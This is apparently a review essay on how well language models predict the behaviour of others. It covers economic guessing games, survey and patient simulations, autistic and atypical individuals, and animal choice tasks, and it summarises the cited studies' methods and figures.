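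Newer models still make large errors about people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models predict people's moves in economic games, among other tasks. When given a player's earlier rounds, the best model, Claude Opus 5, missed the next move by an average of 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. Across the benchmark, the leading general-purpose models' predictions had only 53% to 70% of the spread of real human answers. The models therefore underestimated how much people differ, which is a different mistake from overestimating how rational they are.

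### Guess two thirds of the average

In another test from economics, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The best choice depends on how rational the other players are.

If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked this out and all guess 33, the best guess is 22. One more step gives 15, and the next gives 10. Continuing forever leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium. If everyone chooses 0, nobody can do better by changing their own guess.

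To win, a player has to think exactly one step further than the others. A player who knows that the others will average 30 should guess 20. Guessing 0 is rational only for someone who expects everyone else to guess 0.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play against humans, against other AI models, and against AI models "like you", with 50 answers per model in each condition. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Twelve of the 21 usually guessed exactly 0 against AIs, while others lowered their guesses less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 20 to 9.

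A model that guesses 20 isn't expecting people to be more rational than they are. Kim reports that the most common human guesses are around 22 to 33, and two thirds of an average in that range is between 15 and 22. These models seem to have learned how people usually play this game, perhaps because so much has been written about it. Kim's prompt also named the game, which would have helped them recall it.

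In December 2025, however, news reports about a study by Iuliia Alekseenko, Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues said that ChatGPT and Claude overestimate human players. In the study, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, replayed 16 experiments originally run with people. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says the models played "too smart" and lost. The models did adjust to their opponents, guessing near 0 against people at game theory conferences and much higher against first-year students.

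*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) quotes the study's abstract, which makes the weaker claim that models behaved in a more sophisticated way than the original participants. That alone wouldn't show that the models overrated anyone, because a perfect predictor would also guess lower than the average participant. A model overrates people if it guesses below two thirds of the human average. Kim's models mostly seem to have avoided this, while HSE University's account suggests that the five models often guessed too low. The two studies described the opponents differently and used different comparison groups, which may explain the disagreement.

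The five models also missed that 0 is the best choice when there are only two players. The lower number always wins in that case, so a player doesn't need to predict what the opponent will guess. For example, if the guesses are 0 and 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, which is closer to 0. So these models could apparently expect too much reasoning from others even when they didn't reason well enough themselves.

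In BehaviorBench, where models played against recorded human guesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4.1 tied for the best win rate, 17%. GPT-5.4 won 8% of its sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%, so the newer GPT models' better reasoning evidently didn't help them here. The absolute rates are hard to judge without knowing the group sizes, since an average player in a group of ten wins about 10% of the time.

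### Would 0 have beaten the other AIs?

Kim's tables give each model's average guess against other AIs, so we can check whether the models that guessed 0 were right about their opponents. The rough calculation below is ours, not Kim's.

The average guess across all 28 models is about 8.6, so the target, two thirds of that, is about 5.8. If each model had played its average guess, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with 5.25. A guess of 0 would have lost to any other guess up to about 11. Using each model's median guess instead gives a target of 5.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wins.

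Three older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, raise the average a great deal. GPT-3.5 Turbo's guesses average 47. Without these three models, the target is 3.7, and 0 still loses. If only the twelve models that usually answered 0 are counted, the target falls to about 1, and 0 becomes a good guess. Those twelve were roughly right about AIs that play as they do, but they overestimated the rationality of AI models in general.

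Kim's paper describes the opponents as "other AI models" in the methods section but as "advanced AI models" in the results section, so it is unclear which wording the prompts used. If the models saw the word "advanced", they had a reason to expect strong opponents, and the calculation that leaves out the three older models is fairer.

Kim interprets the lower guesses against AIs as self-awareness, which the paper defines as adjusting one's strategy to the type of opponent. The results show that models hold different beliefs about humans and AIs, but those beliefs could come from a generic picture of each group. People also guess lower against graduate students than against undergraduates, and this only requires a belief about graduate students.

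The "like you" condition comes closer to testing self-knowledge, and 20 of the 21 models guessed slightly lower on average under it than against other AIs. But the phrase may simply suggest a more capable opponent. A model with accurate self-knowledge might also realise that exact copies giving the same answer would tie at any number. A better test would be to ask each model what number it expects its copies to choose, and compare that with the copies' actual choices.

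### What people expect of AI opponents

People also expect AI systems to be rational. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play in groups of three for a £3 prize. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Only 4% chose 0 against other students, compared with 15% against the AI systems.

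Of the eleven students who chose 0 against the AIs, six said that the AIs could reason their way to 0. Four expected everyone to cooperate by choosing 0 and splitting the prize. This is odd, because the players would split the prize equally whenever they all chose the same number, and cooperating doesn't make the prize bigger.

The students always played against people first, so some of the drop may come from practice. In the three sessions where they had played other versions of the game before the relevant round against people, the difference in average guesses was only about 4 points and was not statistically significant.

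The two AIs, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both chose 50. The students who expected them to choose 0 were badly wrong, but they still won. With guesses of 0, 50 and 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won, so someone who learned only from winning or losing would never have found out that their expectations of the AIs were wrong.

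### Why assume rationality at all?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that nobody can understand a speaker without assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and fit together. He called this the principle of charity. In one of his examples, a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar kind of boat. The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or may use the word differently. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. Unless we assume that the friend sees and reasons fairly well, any belief could go with any meaning.

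In the sweets example, an observer who thinks the child picks bags at random learns nothing from the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's goals, so an observer has to assume something about how the agent chooses.

Dennett's defence is more practical. A predictor taking what he calls the intentional stance works out what the target ought to believe, given its situation, and ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act sensibly on both. A person playing a chess computer can often predict its moves this way without knowing anything about its code. Smolin and Wilder found that this also works for strong language models with clearly specified tasks.

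Davidson's principle of charity requires an interpreter to assume that people are mostly sensible, not that they maximise expected value. The friend in his example could be afraid of gambling and still be easy to understand. A predictor runs into trouble when it assumes a particular formula instead and the target departs from that formula in a consistent direction.

Adding random error to the formula doesn't solve this. In the choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, the Boltzmann rule applied to expected value always predicts that most people will gamble. A lower β brings the gamble's predicted share closer to 50% but never below it, so if 65% of people take the $30, no value of β fits. The same is true of about a quarter of the problems that Liu and colleagues used, those where most people chose the machine with the lower expected value. The predictor has to account for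 how people weigh risk.

Rationality doesn't always single out one action. In the inspection game, an employer decides whether to pay for an inspection while a worker decides whether to work or shirk. If the worker always works, the employer should stop inspecting, but then the worker should start shirking, which makes inspections worthwhile again. Ideal players would stay unpredictable by choosing at random with certain probabilities. A predictor can improve on those probabilities only by noticing a real player's habits.

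In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this with the inspection game and a social prediction game, where the predictor watches a player whose choices reflect motives such as greed or dislike of risk. Models predicted the player's actions in the second game almost as accurately as people did. But unlike people, they didn't improve over the rounds and couldn't apply what they had seen of a player to the inspection game. The models may have started with a good idea of how players behave in general and learned little about the individual player.

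Models also sometimes fail to consider the opponent unless told to. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), models earned more in the inspection game when the prompt told them to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. People's choices best fit a theory in which players also consider how their own moves will influence the opponent.

Charity is also riskier when the target is unfamiliar, because the predictor decides what counts as sensible. Suppose the supplier's AI turns down a 16% discount that would still leave it a profit. A charitable purchasing agent may conclude that the supplier has a better offer from another hospital, and raise its bid. But the supplier's managers could have told their AI to refuse every discount above 15%. Dennett recommended that when the intentional stance fails, a predictor should switch to the design stance and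 consider how the system was built and what it was set up to do. Here, the purchasing agent might learn more by asking whether the supplier's AI has a discount limit than by trying to guess its strategy.

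## How well do language models predict unusual people?

The human buyer at the neighbouring hospital may be atypical, perhaps because she is autistic or so new to the job that she has never read a supply contract. An AI purchasing agent that predicts what most buyers would do will be wrong about her wherever she differs from them. Because such people are rare, a predictor can score well on average and still be useless for predicting them.

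### Predicting how groups answer

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, gambles, opinion surveys and personality questionnaires, from people in more than 130 countries. They had 45 models predict what share of a group would choose each answer, and scored each prediction as

S = 100 × (1 − d(P, Q)/d(P, U)).

P is the real split of answers, Q is the predicted split, U is an even split, and d is half the sum of the differences between the shares. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives. An even split puts this at 50% and misses by 30 points. A model that predicts 62% misses by 18 points, so it scores 100 × (1 − 18/30), or 40. (The benchmark actually divides by the average miss across a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

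The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20. Ten scored below 0, which means that assuming an even split would have worked better. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. More reasoning made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly with it, to 39.5. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the simulated people too rational. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best score today is probably higher.

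Across 13 pairs of models, post-training, which turns a network into an assistant, improved predictions by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where opinion was most divided. The effect changed from helpful to harmful at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means that the answers are evenly spread. On a question with two options, that is roughly a 76–24 split. Pre-training rewards a network for giving some probability to everything people write, whereas post-training rewards it for finding one good reply. An assistant may therefore have learned to leave out minority answers that an accurate prediction would include.

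Models did worst on datasets about traits that developers train assistants to avoid. On questionnaires about manipulating others and believing conspiracy theories, even the best models often made less accurate predictions than an even split across the possible answers.

Hu and colleagues also found that specific groups were harder to predict than whole populations. When they asked about people with a particular level of religious practice, scores were an average of 9.9 points lower than on the same questions about everyone. The drop was 5.0 points for political groups, 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for men and women. These figures probably overstate the usual difficulty because they come from the questions on which groups differed most, though knowing someone's group should also be most useful on those questions.

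### Describing a group from outside

A language model's training data may include a lot of text about a group but very little by its members. Most online text doesn't state who wrote it, and a sentence that mentions "a blind person" may well come from someone who can see. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that models therefore tend to portray groups as outsiders imagine them.

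One study, with 3,200 people and four models from 2023, tested whether a model answering as a member of a group gives answers closer to those of actual members or to those of outsiders imagining them. Some people answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they thought a member of another group would. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model said it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". Outsiders asked to imagine being blind tend to think about blindness, though blind people have opinions on immigration for the same reasons as everyone else.

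One question asked what it is like to belong to a given group in American society. When the four models answered as people with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to what outsiders imagined the group would say than to what its members wrote in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each model). For White people, the figure was 23 of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention being White, so the text that does mention it comes disproportionately from others. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to what Black men themselves wrote, perhaps because people's names appear next to the text they write.

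### Making everyone in a group alike

Models can also describe the typical member of a group well but give every other member the same description, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. When models answered as non-binary people, they often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as though everyone in the group had the same experience, but one real participant used both "he" and "they". When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered a question 100 times, their answers typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale.

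Two people with equally severe depression can have quite different symptoms. On the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Two people could both score 18, one by giving every symptom a 2 and the other by giving six symptoms a 3 and the other three a 0.

*The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models playing depressed patients with real respondents who had the same total scores on a depression questionnaire. At totals from 15 to 24, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of their responses, while only 47% to 62% of real respondents did. Two real people's responses differed from each other 3 to 8.6 times as much as two responses from the same model. Most of these respondents weren't patients, but the models were also too uniform when compared with 2,359 older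 adults entering a depression trial in rural China. Models told that they had mild depression also exaggerated it, giving a median total of 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

*The Average Patient* uses information theory to explain why a short description produces so little variety. Entropy, H, measures variety in bits, where one bit distinguishes two equally likely cases and two bits distinguish four. If Π is the description given to the model and Xₖ is its answer to question k, the variety of its complete responses obeys

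H(X) ≤ H(Π) + Σ H(Xₖ | Π).

Simulated patients can differ because their descriptions differ and because the model's answers can vary randomly even when the description is the same. A description that only names one of four levels of severity supplies at most two bits of information. If the model then answers each question the same way every time, the simulation can produce only four different patients, however many times someone runs it.

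Making the answers more random raises the second term but doesn't produce realistic patients, because real symptoms go together in patterns, as poor sleep and tiredness do. *The Average Patient* measured how closely these patterns matched those in a large American survey. The correlations with the survey were 0.53 to 0.77 for real samples and 0.13 to 0.61 for the models. Adding enough random noise to make the models as varied as people reduced the models' correlations to between 0.01 and 0.12. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues turned up GPT-4's randomness setting, its writing became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

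People who pretend to be ill flatten the illness much less than models do. In a study of post-traumatic symptoms, 39 uninjured students pretended to be injured to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores (95% interval: 75% to 103%). Models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often. The pretenders may have started from their own uneven mix of complaints, which a model doesn't have.

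The same uniformity makes simulated answers easy to spot in ordinary surveys. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 models as survey respondents and found that their answers were almost always distinguishable from people's.

### Simulated people who know too much

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) asked models to play members of the public estimating obscure quantities. With some models, including GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave exactly correct answers, such as 660°C for the melting point of aluminium. They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old called Alice wonders how long it would take to get to the moon. Alice divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts this to 166 days. Earlier GPT models gave less accurate estimates, so Aher and colleagues suspected that training models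 to be truthful had made the simulated people too accurate.

Simulated children can have adult habits as well as adult knowledge. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) describes a simulation in which a seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired. The simulated older adults were hard to tell from middle-aged ones and rarely mentioned their health.

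Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured the gap with reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They told models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always be right.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Real pupils | 69% |
| Random guessing | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% |

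The models were even further off on the spread of pupils' scores, and random guessing came closer than any of them. Newer and more capable models were no better, and in this comparison were slightly worse.

These results show that the simulation fails, but not necessarily that the models are wrong about what children know. Suppose that 69% of pupils answer each question correctly. The typical pupil's answer is then always correct, so a model with perfect estimates of each question's difficulty could follow the instructions and score 100%. It would be ignoring the differences between pupils rather than overestimating their knowledge. Asking the model what percentage of pupils would choose each answer would help to distinguish these two errors.

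Language models also show more knowledge than the people they simulate would have when they are in conversation, where no test format can explain it. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (2026) calls this "competence leakage" and studies it in 3,339 remarks that simulated young learners made to human teachers. Trainee teachers who practise on such a learner may overestimate how well their explanations work.

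Adding random mistakes wouldn't fix this, because a weak student's mistakes usually have a pattern. A student who thinks that 0.25 is larger than 0.5, because 25 is larger than 5, will still correctly say that 0.75 is larger than 0.5. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends specifying what a simulated student knows and which misconceptions it has. That requires someone to find out what the real student gets wrong.

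More capable models may not be much better at imitating depressed patients either. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that smaller models sometimes talked more like these patients than larger ones did, although some of the conversations it used for comparison came from actors.

### How much do models know about the individual?

Groups and averages leave out how individuals differ. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 and one woman's support is 20, her deviation is −40. Predicting 60 for everybody would be nearly right about most people but 40 points wrong about her.

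Ahn and colleagues used four public datasets in which models had predicted the answers of specific people. The models predicted fairly well which questions would get higher average answers, with a correlation of 0.77 in one dataset of 1,728 people. But their predictions explained very little of how individuals differed from the average.

| What GPT-4.1 was told about the person | Share of variation in deviations explained |
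|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10% |
| Demographics, such as age and sex | 2.19% |
| Demographics and the full record of earlier surveys | 4.44% |

These shares are squared correlations. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the last figure. Swapping the predictions between people reduced the 4.44% to almost nothing, so the model was using some information about each person. Still, in all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model. That baseline requires other people's answers to the same question, so a model could still be useful for a question nobody has asked before.

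In a second dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in their deviations was stable, which is the noise ceiling for these predictions. The model explained only 5.3% of the variation, or about 9% of the ceiling, so most of the variation it missed was stable.

Most of the stable variation in people's answers was specific to particular questions. A general tendency to give higher or lower answers accounted for only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variation. The other 54.8 came from differences such as liking jazz more than most people do while disliking coriander. A general description of someone contains little information about such preferences. The models recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Models did much better on questions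 about which policies people supported, perhaps because the descriptions contained more relevant information.

### A label or a person's own words

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four students working on a group assignment. In each run, they identified one student as autistic by adding only that label to the student's description. Each student had the label in 30 of the 120 runs. After each conversation, the researchers questioned the simulated students about it.

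In the simulation, non-autistic students said 77% of the time that they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism. Autistic students said the equivalent 39% of the time, but they blamed difficulties on their partner's not being autistic 76% of the time, while non-autistic students blamed their partner's autism 35% of the time. Some of these questions invited answers about autism. When asked only whether there had been difficulties, non-autistic students reported them in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. The model generally portrayed the autistic student as depending on patient classmates to take part. Park and colleagues didn't compare the simulation with real students, so their study measures how the model portrays autistic people, not how accurately it predicts them.

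*Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles* (Chiappone, Marocco and Milano, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o could answer questionnaires as specific people. Twenty-six Italian adults answered 29 open questions in writing and completed four questionnaires about autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). GPT-4o read each person's answers to the open questions and filled in the questionnaires as that person. Its average error was 25% of the length of the answer scale, compared with 45% for random answers.

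The model did no better than chance on the Attention to Detail part of an autism questionnaire. Its error was 0.44, compared with 0.40 for random answers. Chiappone and colleagues suggest that people reveal less about this trait when they describe themselves. On two of the four questionnaires, errors were larger for people with stronger traits. For hyperactivity, errors averaged 0.90 points for the 11 people with high scores overall and 0.29 for the other 15. This may be partly because people with few symptoms give the lowest answer to most questions, which is easy to predict.

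The participants were volunteers aged 21 to 36, mostly women, and able to describe themselves at length. The interview also asked about many of the same traits as the questionnaires, so GPT-4o was partly converting what people had already said into questionnaire answers. Random answers are an easy baseline to beat, and given the results from Ahn and colleagues, a better test would be whether GPT-4o also beat the average participant's answers.

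The two studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing them can't show how much better a person's own words are than a label. *The Average Patient* provides a more direct comparison. When a model received a real person's symptom profile and only had to put it into words, its interviews recovered half to two thirds of the missing variety. An AI assessor then placed about half of the simulated patients in the right severity range, compared with a quarter when the model had been told only the severity.

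Language models can predict a person's opinion better when they know what the person already thought than when they know only the person's demographics and personality. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person. Five of the six showed no significant overall bias in predicting final opinions when given the person's real starting opinion, but all six failed when they had to invent the starting opinion from demographics and personality.

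Even with the right starting point, the predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Real people changed their opinions less often than the models predicted, but by more when they did. Predicting that each person would repeat their first answer would therefore be hard to beat. Pohl and colleagues also warn that errors could build up in longer simulations, because each round starts from the previous round's opinions.

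For the purchasing agent, this suggests asking the buyer what she thinks of joint orders before trying to persuade her. Her answer is likely to be more useful than her age, her job title or a diagnosis.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

When a predictor fails to understand an unusual person, the predictor may be partly at fault. Psychologists long attributed difficulties between autistic and non-autistic people to a weak theory of mind in autistic people. Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, argued that the failure is mutual and called it the double empathy problem. *The social self*, a review of research on social interaction, quotes his description of it as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)". The breakdown becomes more likely the more the two people's dispositions differ.

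If Milton is right, autistic people should communicate better with each other than with non-autistic people. *Do you feel me* describes an experiment in which people passed information along a chain. All-autistic and all-non-autistic chains passed it on more accurately than mixed chains, and people in mixed chains reported less rapport. A larger replication in 2025 reportedly found no loss of accuracy in mixed chains, so the difference in accuracy may not be real.

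The same signal can mean different things to different people. *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that more eye contact and more small responses such as "mm-hm" go with higher rapport between non-autistic people but lower rapport between autistic people. A non-autistic person who judged by their own habits would consistently mistake an autistic partner's averted gaze for a lack of interest.

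But similarity doesn't always help. *Do you feel me* also describes a study in which non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones. Autistic people found the autistic faces just as hard as non-autistic people did. If people relied only on self-simulation, the autistic participants should have done better.

*Barriers to healthcare and a ‘triple empathy problem’* argues that autistic people often understand non-autistic people better than the reverse, because having to live in a world arranged by non-autistic people gives them more practice. But in the simulation by Park and colleagues, the non-autistic students did most of the adapting. That looks like the outsider's view that Wang and colleagues found for other groups.

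An outsider may also fail to notice the mistake. *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* cites research in which non-autistic people overestimated how helpful they were when communicating with autistic people. Researchers often check simulated patients by asking clinicians whether the transcripts seem plausible. But a clinician who shares the model's assumptions about a condition could approve a transcript that patients would find wrong. Comparing the simulation with what patients say avoids this problem.

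## How well do language models predict animals?

Animals are probably the hardest natural test of whether a predictor can model an unfamiliar agent. They differ from both language models and people in their senses, bodies and evolutionary history. Everything a language model reads about them is second-hand, and unlike real patients, they can't point out mistakes in a simulation of themselves.

### Living in a different world

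The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in the early twentieth century that each species lives in its own *Umwelt*, the world as its senses present it. His best-known example is the tick, which has no eyes. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a patch with little hair and bites. Someone who described the meadow in detail but left out smell and temperature could not predict what the tick would do.

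In Gordon's account of self-simulation, an observer simulating a man on his phone leaves out the puddle the man hasn't seen. To simulate a tick, the observer would have to leave out almost everything they can see and add a smell they may not notice.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a related argument about bats in 1974. A person can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down and catching insects in their mouth, but this only tells them what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel's argument is about experience, and a zoologist can predict a lot about how a bat hunts from the physics of echoes without knowing what echolocation feels like. So his argument is a bigger problem for predicting bats by imagining being one than for predicting them from a theory.

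Predictors can also give animals too much credit. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. His terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched the dog discover the trick by accident and gradually get better at it, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought Tony understood latches.

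Morgan's rule matters for prediction because different explanations can fit the same behaviour but lead to different predictions when circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. Crows that use cars as nutcrackers should drop more nuts when a car is coming, while crows that just drop nuts on hard surfaces should not. Daniel Cristol and colleagues tested this in 1997 and found that cars made no difference. But the nutcracker explanation is a better story, and it may well appear more often than the correction in a language model's training data.

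Following the rule too strictly causes the opposite error. Western scrub jays hide food in many places and don't search for a hidden worm once it has had time to spoil. A predictor that expected them simply to return to their favourite food would be wrong. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that sceptics about animal minds need to justify treating their own view as the default. A predictor doesn't need a default, since it can give both explanations some probability and look for a situation where they predict different behaviour.

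### Using a language model to write the theory

Language models can help predict animal behavior very well when they can check their ideas against data. The best evidence comes from experiments in which an animal repeatedly chooses between uncertain rewards. For example, a rat pokes its nose into one of two ports, each of which gives a reward with a probability that drifts over time. The rat can learn which port is better only by trying both.

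The standard agent model for this task keeps a value V for each port and updates it after each visit by

V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α is the animal's learning rate. If V is 0.5 and α is 0.2, a reward raises V to 0.6 and a miss lowers it to 0.4. A Boltzmann rule then converts the values into the probability of choosing each port. Researchers have spent years improving this by hand, for instance by adding a tendency to repeat the last choice.

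In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to improve programs that predict the choices of people and animals. The language model reads some existing programs and writes a variation. A computer scores the new program by how well it predicts real choices, and the highest-scoring programs go back to the language model. The data came from 862 people, 20 rats and 347 fruit flies. For all three species, the best programs outperformed the best hand-made agent models.

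A successor called DataDIVER extended the method to monkeys and to a second rat task, in which the rat's choice affects the reward only through a random intermediate step. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) scored each program by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the subjects' actual choices. A program that gave probabilities of 80% and 45% to two choices would score √(0.8 × 0.45), or 60%.

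The scores come only from the half of the subjects whose data played no part in developing the programs. For each of these subjects, the researchers set adjustable numbers such as the learning rate using half of the sessions, and scored the program on the other half. Each fly had only one session, so the fly program describes flies in aggregate. The table gives the results for the most accurate programs, in percentage points.

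| Subjects and task | Gain over the best hand-made agent model | Compared with a neural network trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | 5.8 | 0.9 lower |
| Rats, two ports | 0.50 | No clear difference |
| Fruit flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 higher |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.47 | 1.0 higher |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 higher |

The gains for animals are small but not negligible. If a hand-made agent model scored 60% and a new program scored 60.5%, a record of 1,000 choices would be about 4,000 times as probable under the new program. That would be strong evidence that the new program describes the animal better, even though its predictions of any single choice would be only slightly better.

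The most accurate programs were long and repetitive, and about 13 times as complex as the hand-made ones by a standard measure of how hard code is to understand. In a second stage, the language model had to simplify them without letting accuracy fall below a set level. The simplest versions were easier to understand than the hand-made programs, and most still predicted better.

One discovery came from a task in which monkeys chose among three images, and experimenters occasionally replaced one with a new image. Monkeys like to try new images. The hand-made agent model represented this by giving each new image a high starting value, as if it had already been rewarding. But as the monkey experienced rewards, the model reduced this bonus at the same rate as it updated any other expectation, and it underestimated how strongly monkeys initially preferred new images. Eight of the nine simplified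 programs instead tracked each image's average reward separately from its novelty, which faded independently. The programs also made choices more random when the images had similar values.

The programs differed more between species than researchers' agent models usually do. In the programs for people, the latest reward for an option replaced its old value. The programs for flies adjusted values gradually, at a rate that depended on recent experience. An agent model that works for one species may therefore be a poor starting point for another. However, some of the difference may come from the tasks, since people earned between 1 and 100 points and flies either got a reward or didn't.

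### How much of the work did the data do?

DataDIVER shows that a language model can find a good agent model of an animal when data are used to correct its mistakes, but not that it could have predicted the monkeys' choices unaided. Each run took 100,000 steps, and real choices determined which programs were kept. Even the finished programs needed past choices to set their adjustable numbers. Kasenberg and colleagues also caution that a program can predict well without matching the mechanism in the animal's brain.

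The language model contributed ideas from the scientific literature to its programs, such as learning rates and forgetting. One could measure that contribution by scoring the first program it writes for a new species, before it receives any feedback.

Accurate prediction in these tasks doesn't require knowledge of animals. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained very small networks without any text. Each network carries a few numbers from one trial to the next and updates them after each choice and reward. Networks with one to four of these numbers predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than over 30 classical agent models.

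The networks even beat agent models that assumed ideal reasoning with full knowledge of the task. The animals didn't behave optimally, so assuming they did would cause avoidable errors. But the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to overtake the classical agent models. In one task, Ji-An and colleagues reduced this from 3,000 trials to 350 for a representative mouse by first training a larger network on all the mice. Neither method would have data to fit for an animal that nobody has recorded.

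Language models can also predict an animal's behavior directly from a record of its past behavior, without writing a program. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the histories of seven mice into the prompts of open models from the Qwen and Llama families. On each trial, an image appeared on one side of a screen, sometimes very faintly, and the mouse turned a wheel to choose a side. With more than 1,000 past trials in the prompt, the language models predicted the next choice correctly 86.2% of the time. An agent model designed by neuroscientists, which assumes that a mouse switches between hidden strategies, was correct 82.2% of the time.

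That is impressive for models without any special training. However, a trained mouse usually chooses the side with the image, so always predicting that side would be a strong baseline. The mouse's history was a sequence of symbols, much like the artificial sequences Dai and colleagues used elsewhere in the study. The models probably succeeded by finding patterns in the sequence rather than using anything they had read about mice.

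The language models did much worse on rats in the two-port task, where no image shows which port will give a reward. Adding more of a rat's history helped only slightly, and the models still did far worse than the program that Castro and colleagues had found for the same data. The models had also done poorly on the artificial sequences when the outcomes were very random and the hidden state behind them changed slowly. So a long record is not always enough for accurate prediction, even when the model can read all of it.

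### Language models in the rat's maze

Another way to compare language models with animals is to give both the same tasks. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) converts nine classic rodent experiments into grids of text characters. The model can move forward, turn left or right, or stay still. It has to infer the goal from rewards and penalties, as a rodent would.

Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with 38% for random moves and about 79% for rodents. The rodent figure is rough, because Bugaud estimated it from published learning curves after several training sessions, and the rodents were not tested on the text version. The models' scores are on the high side, because they use the best of three ways of drawing each task.

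The results on individual tasks are more informative than the average. In the radial arm maze, an animal has to collect food from four of eight arms without revisiting any. Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with an estimated 70% for rodents. In the shuttle box, a signal warns the animal to cross to the other side before it gets a shock. Rats again score about 70%, but most frontier models scored between 10% and 40%. Bugaud suggests that these models are too cautious to act early, when the rewards are still hard to interpret. A much simpler program succeeded every time. It learned the value of each action by trial and error and kept a map of which situations led to which.

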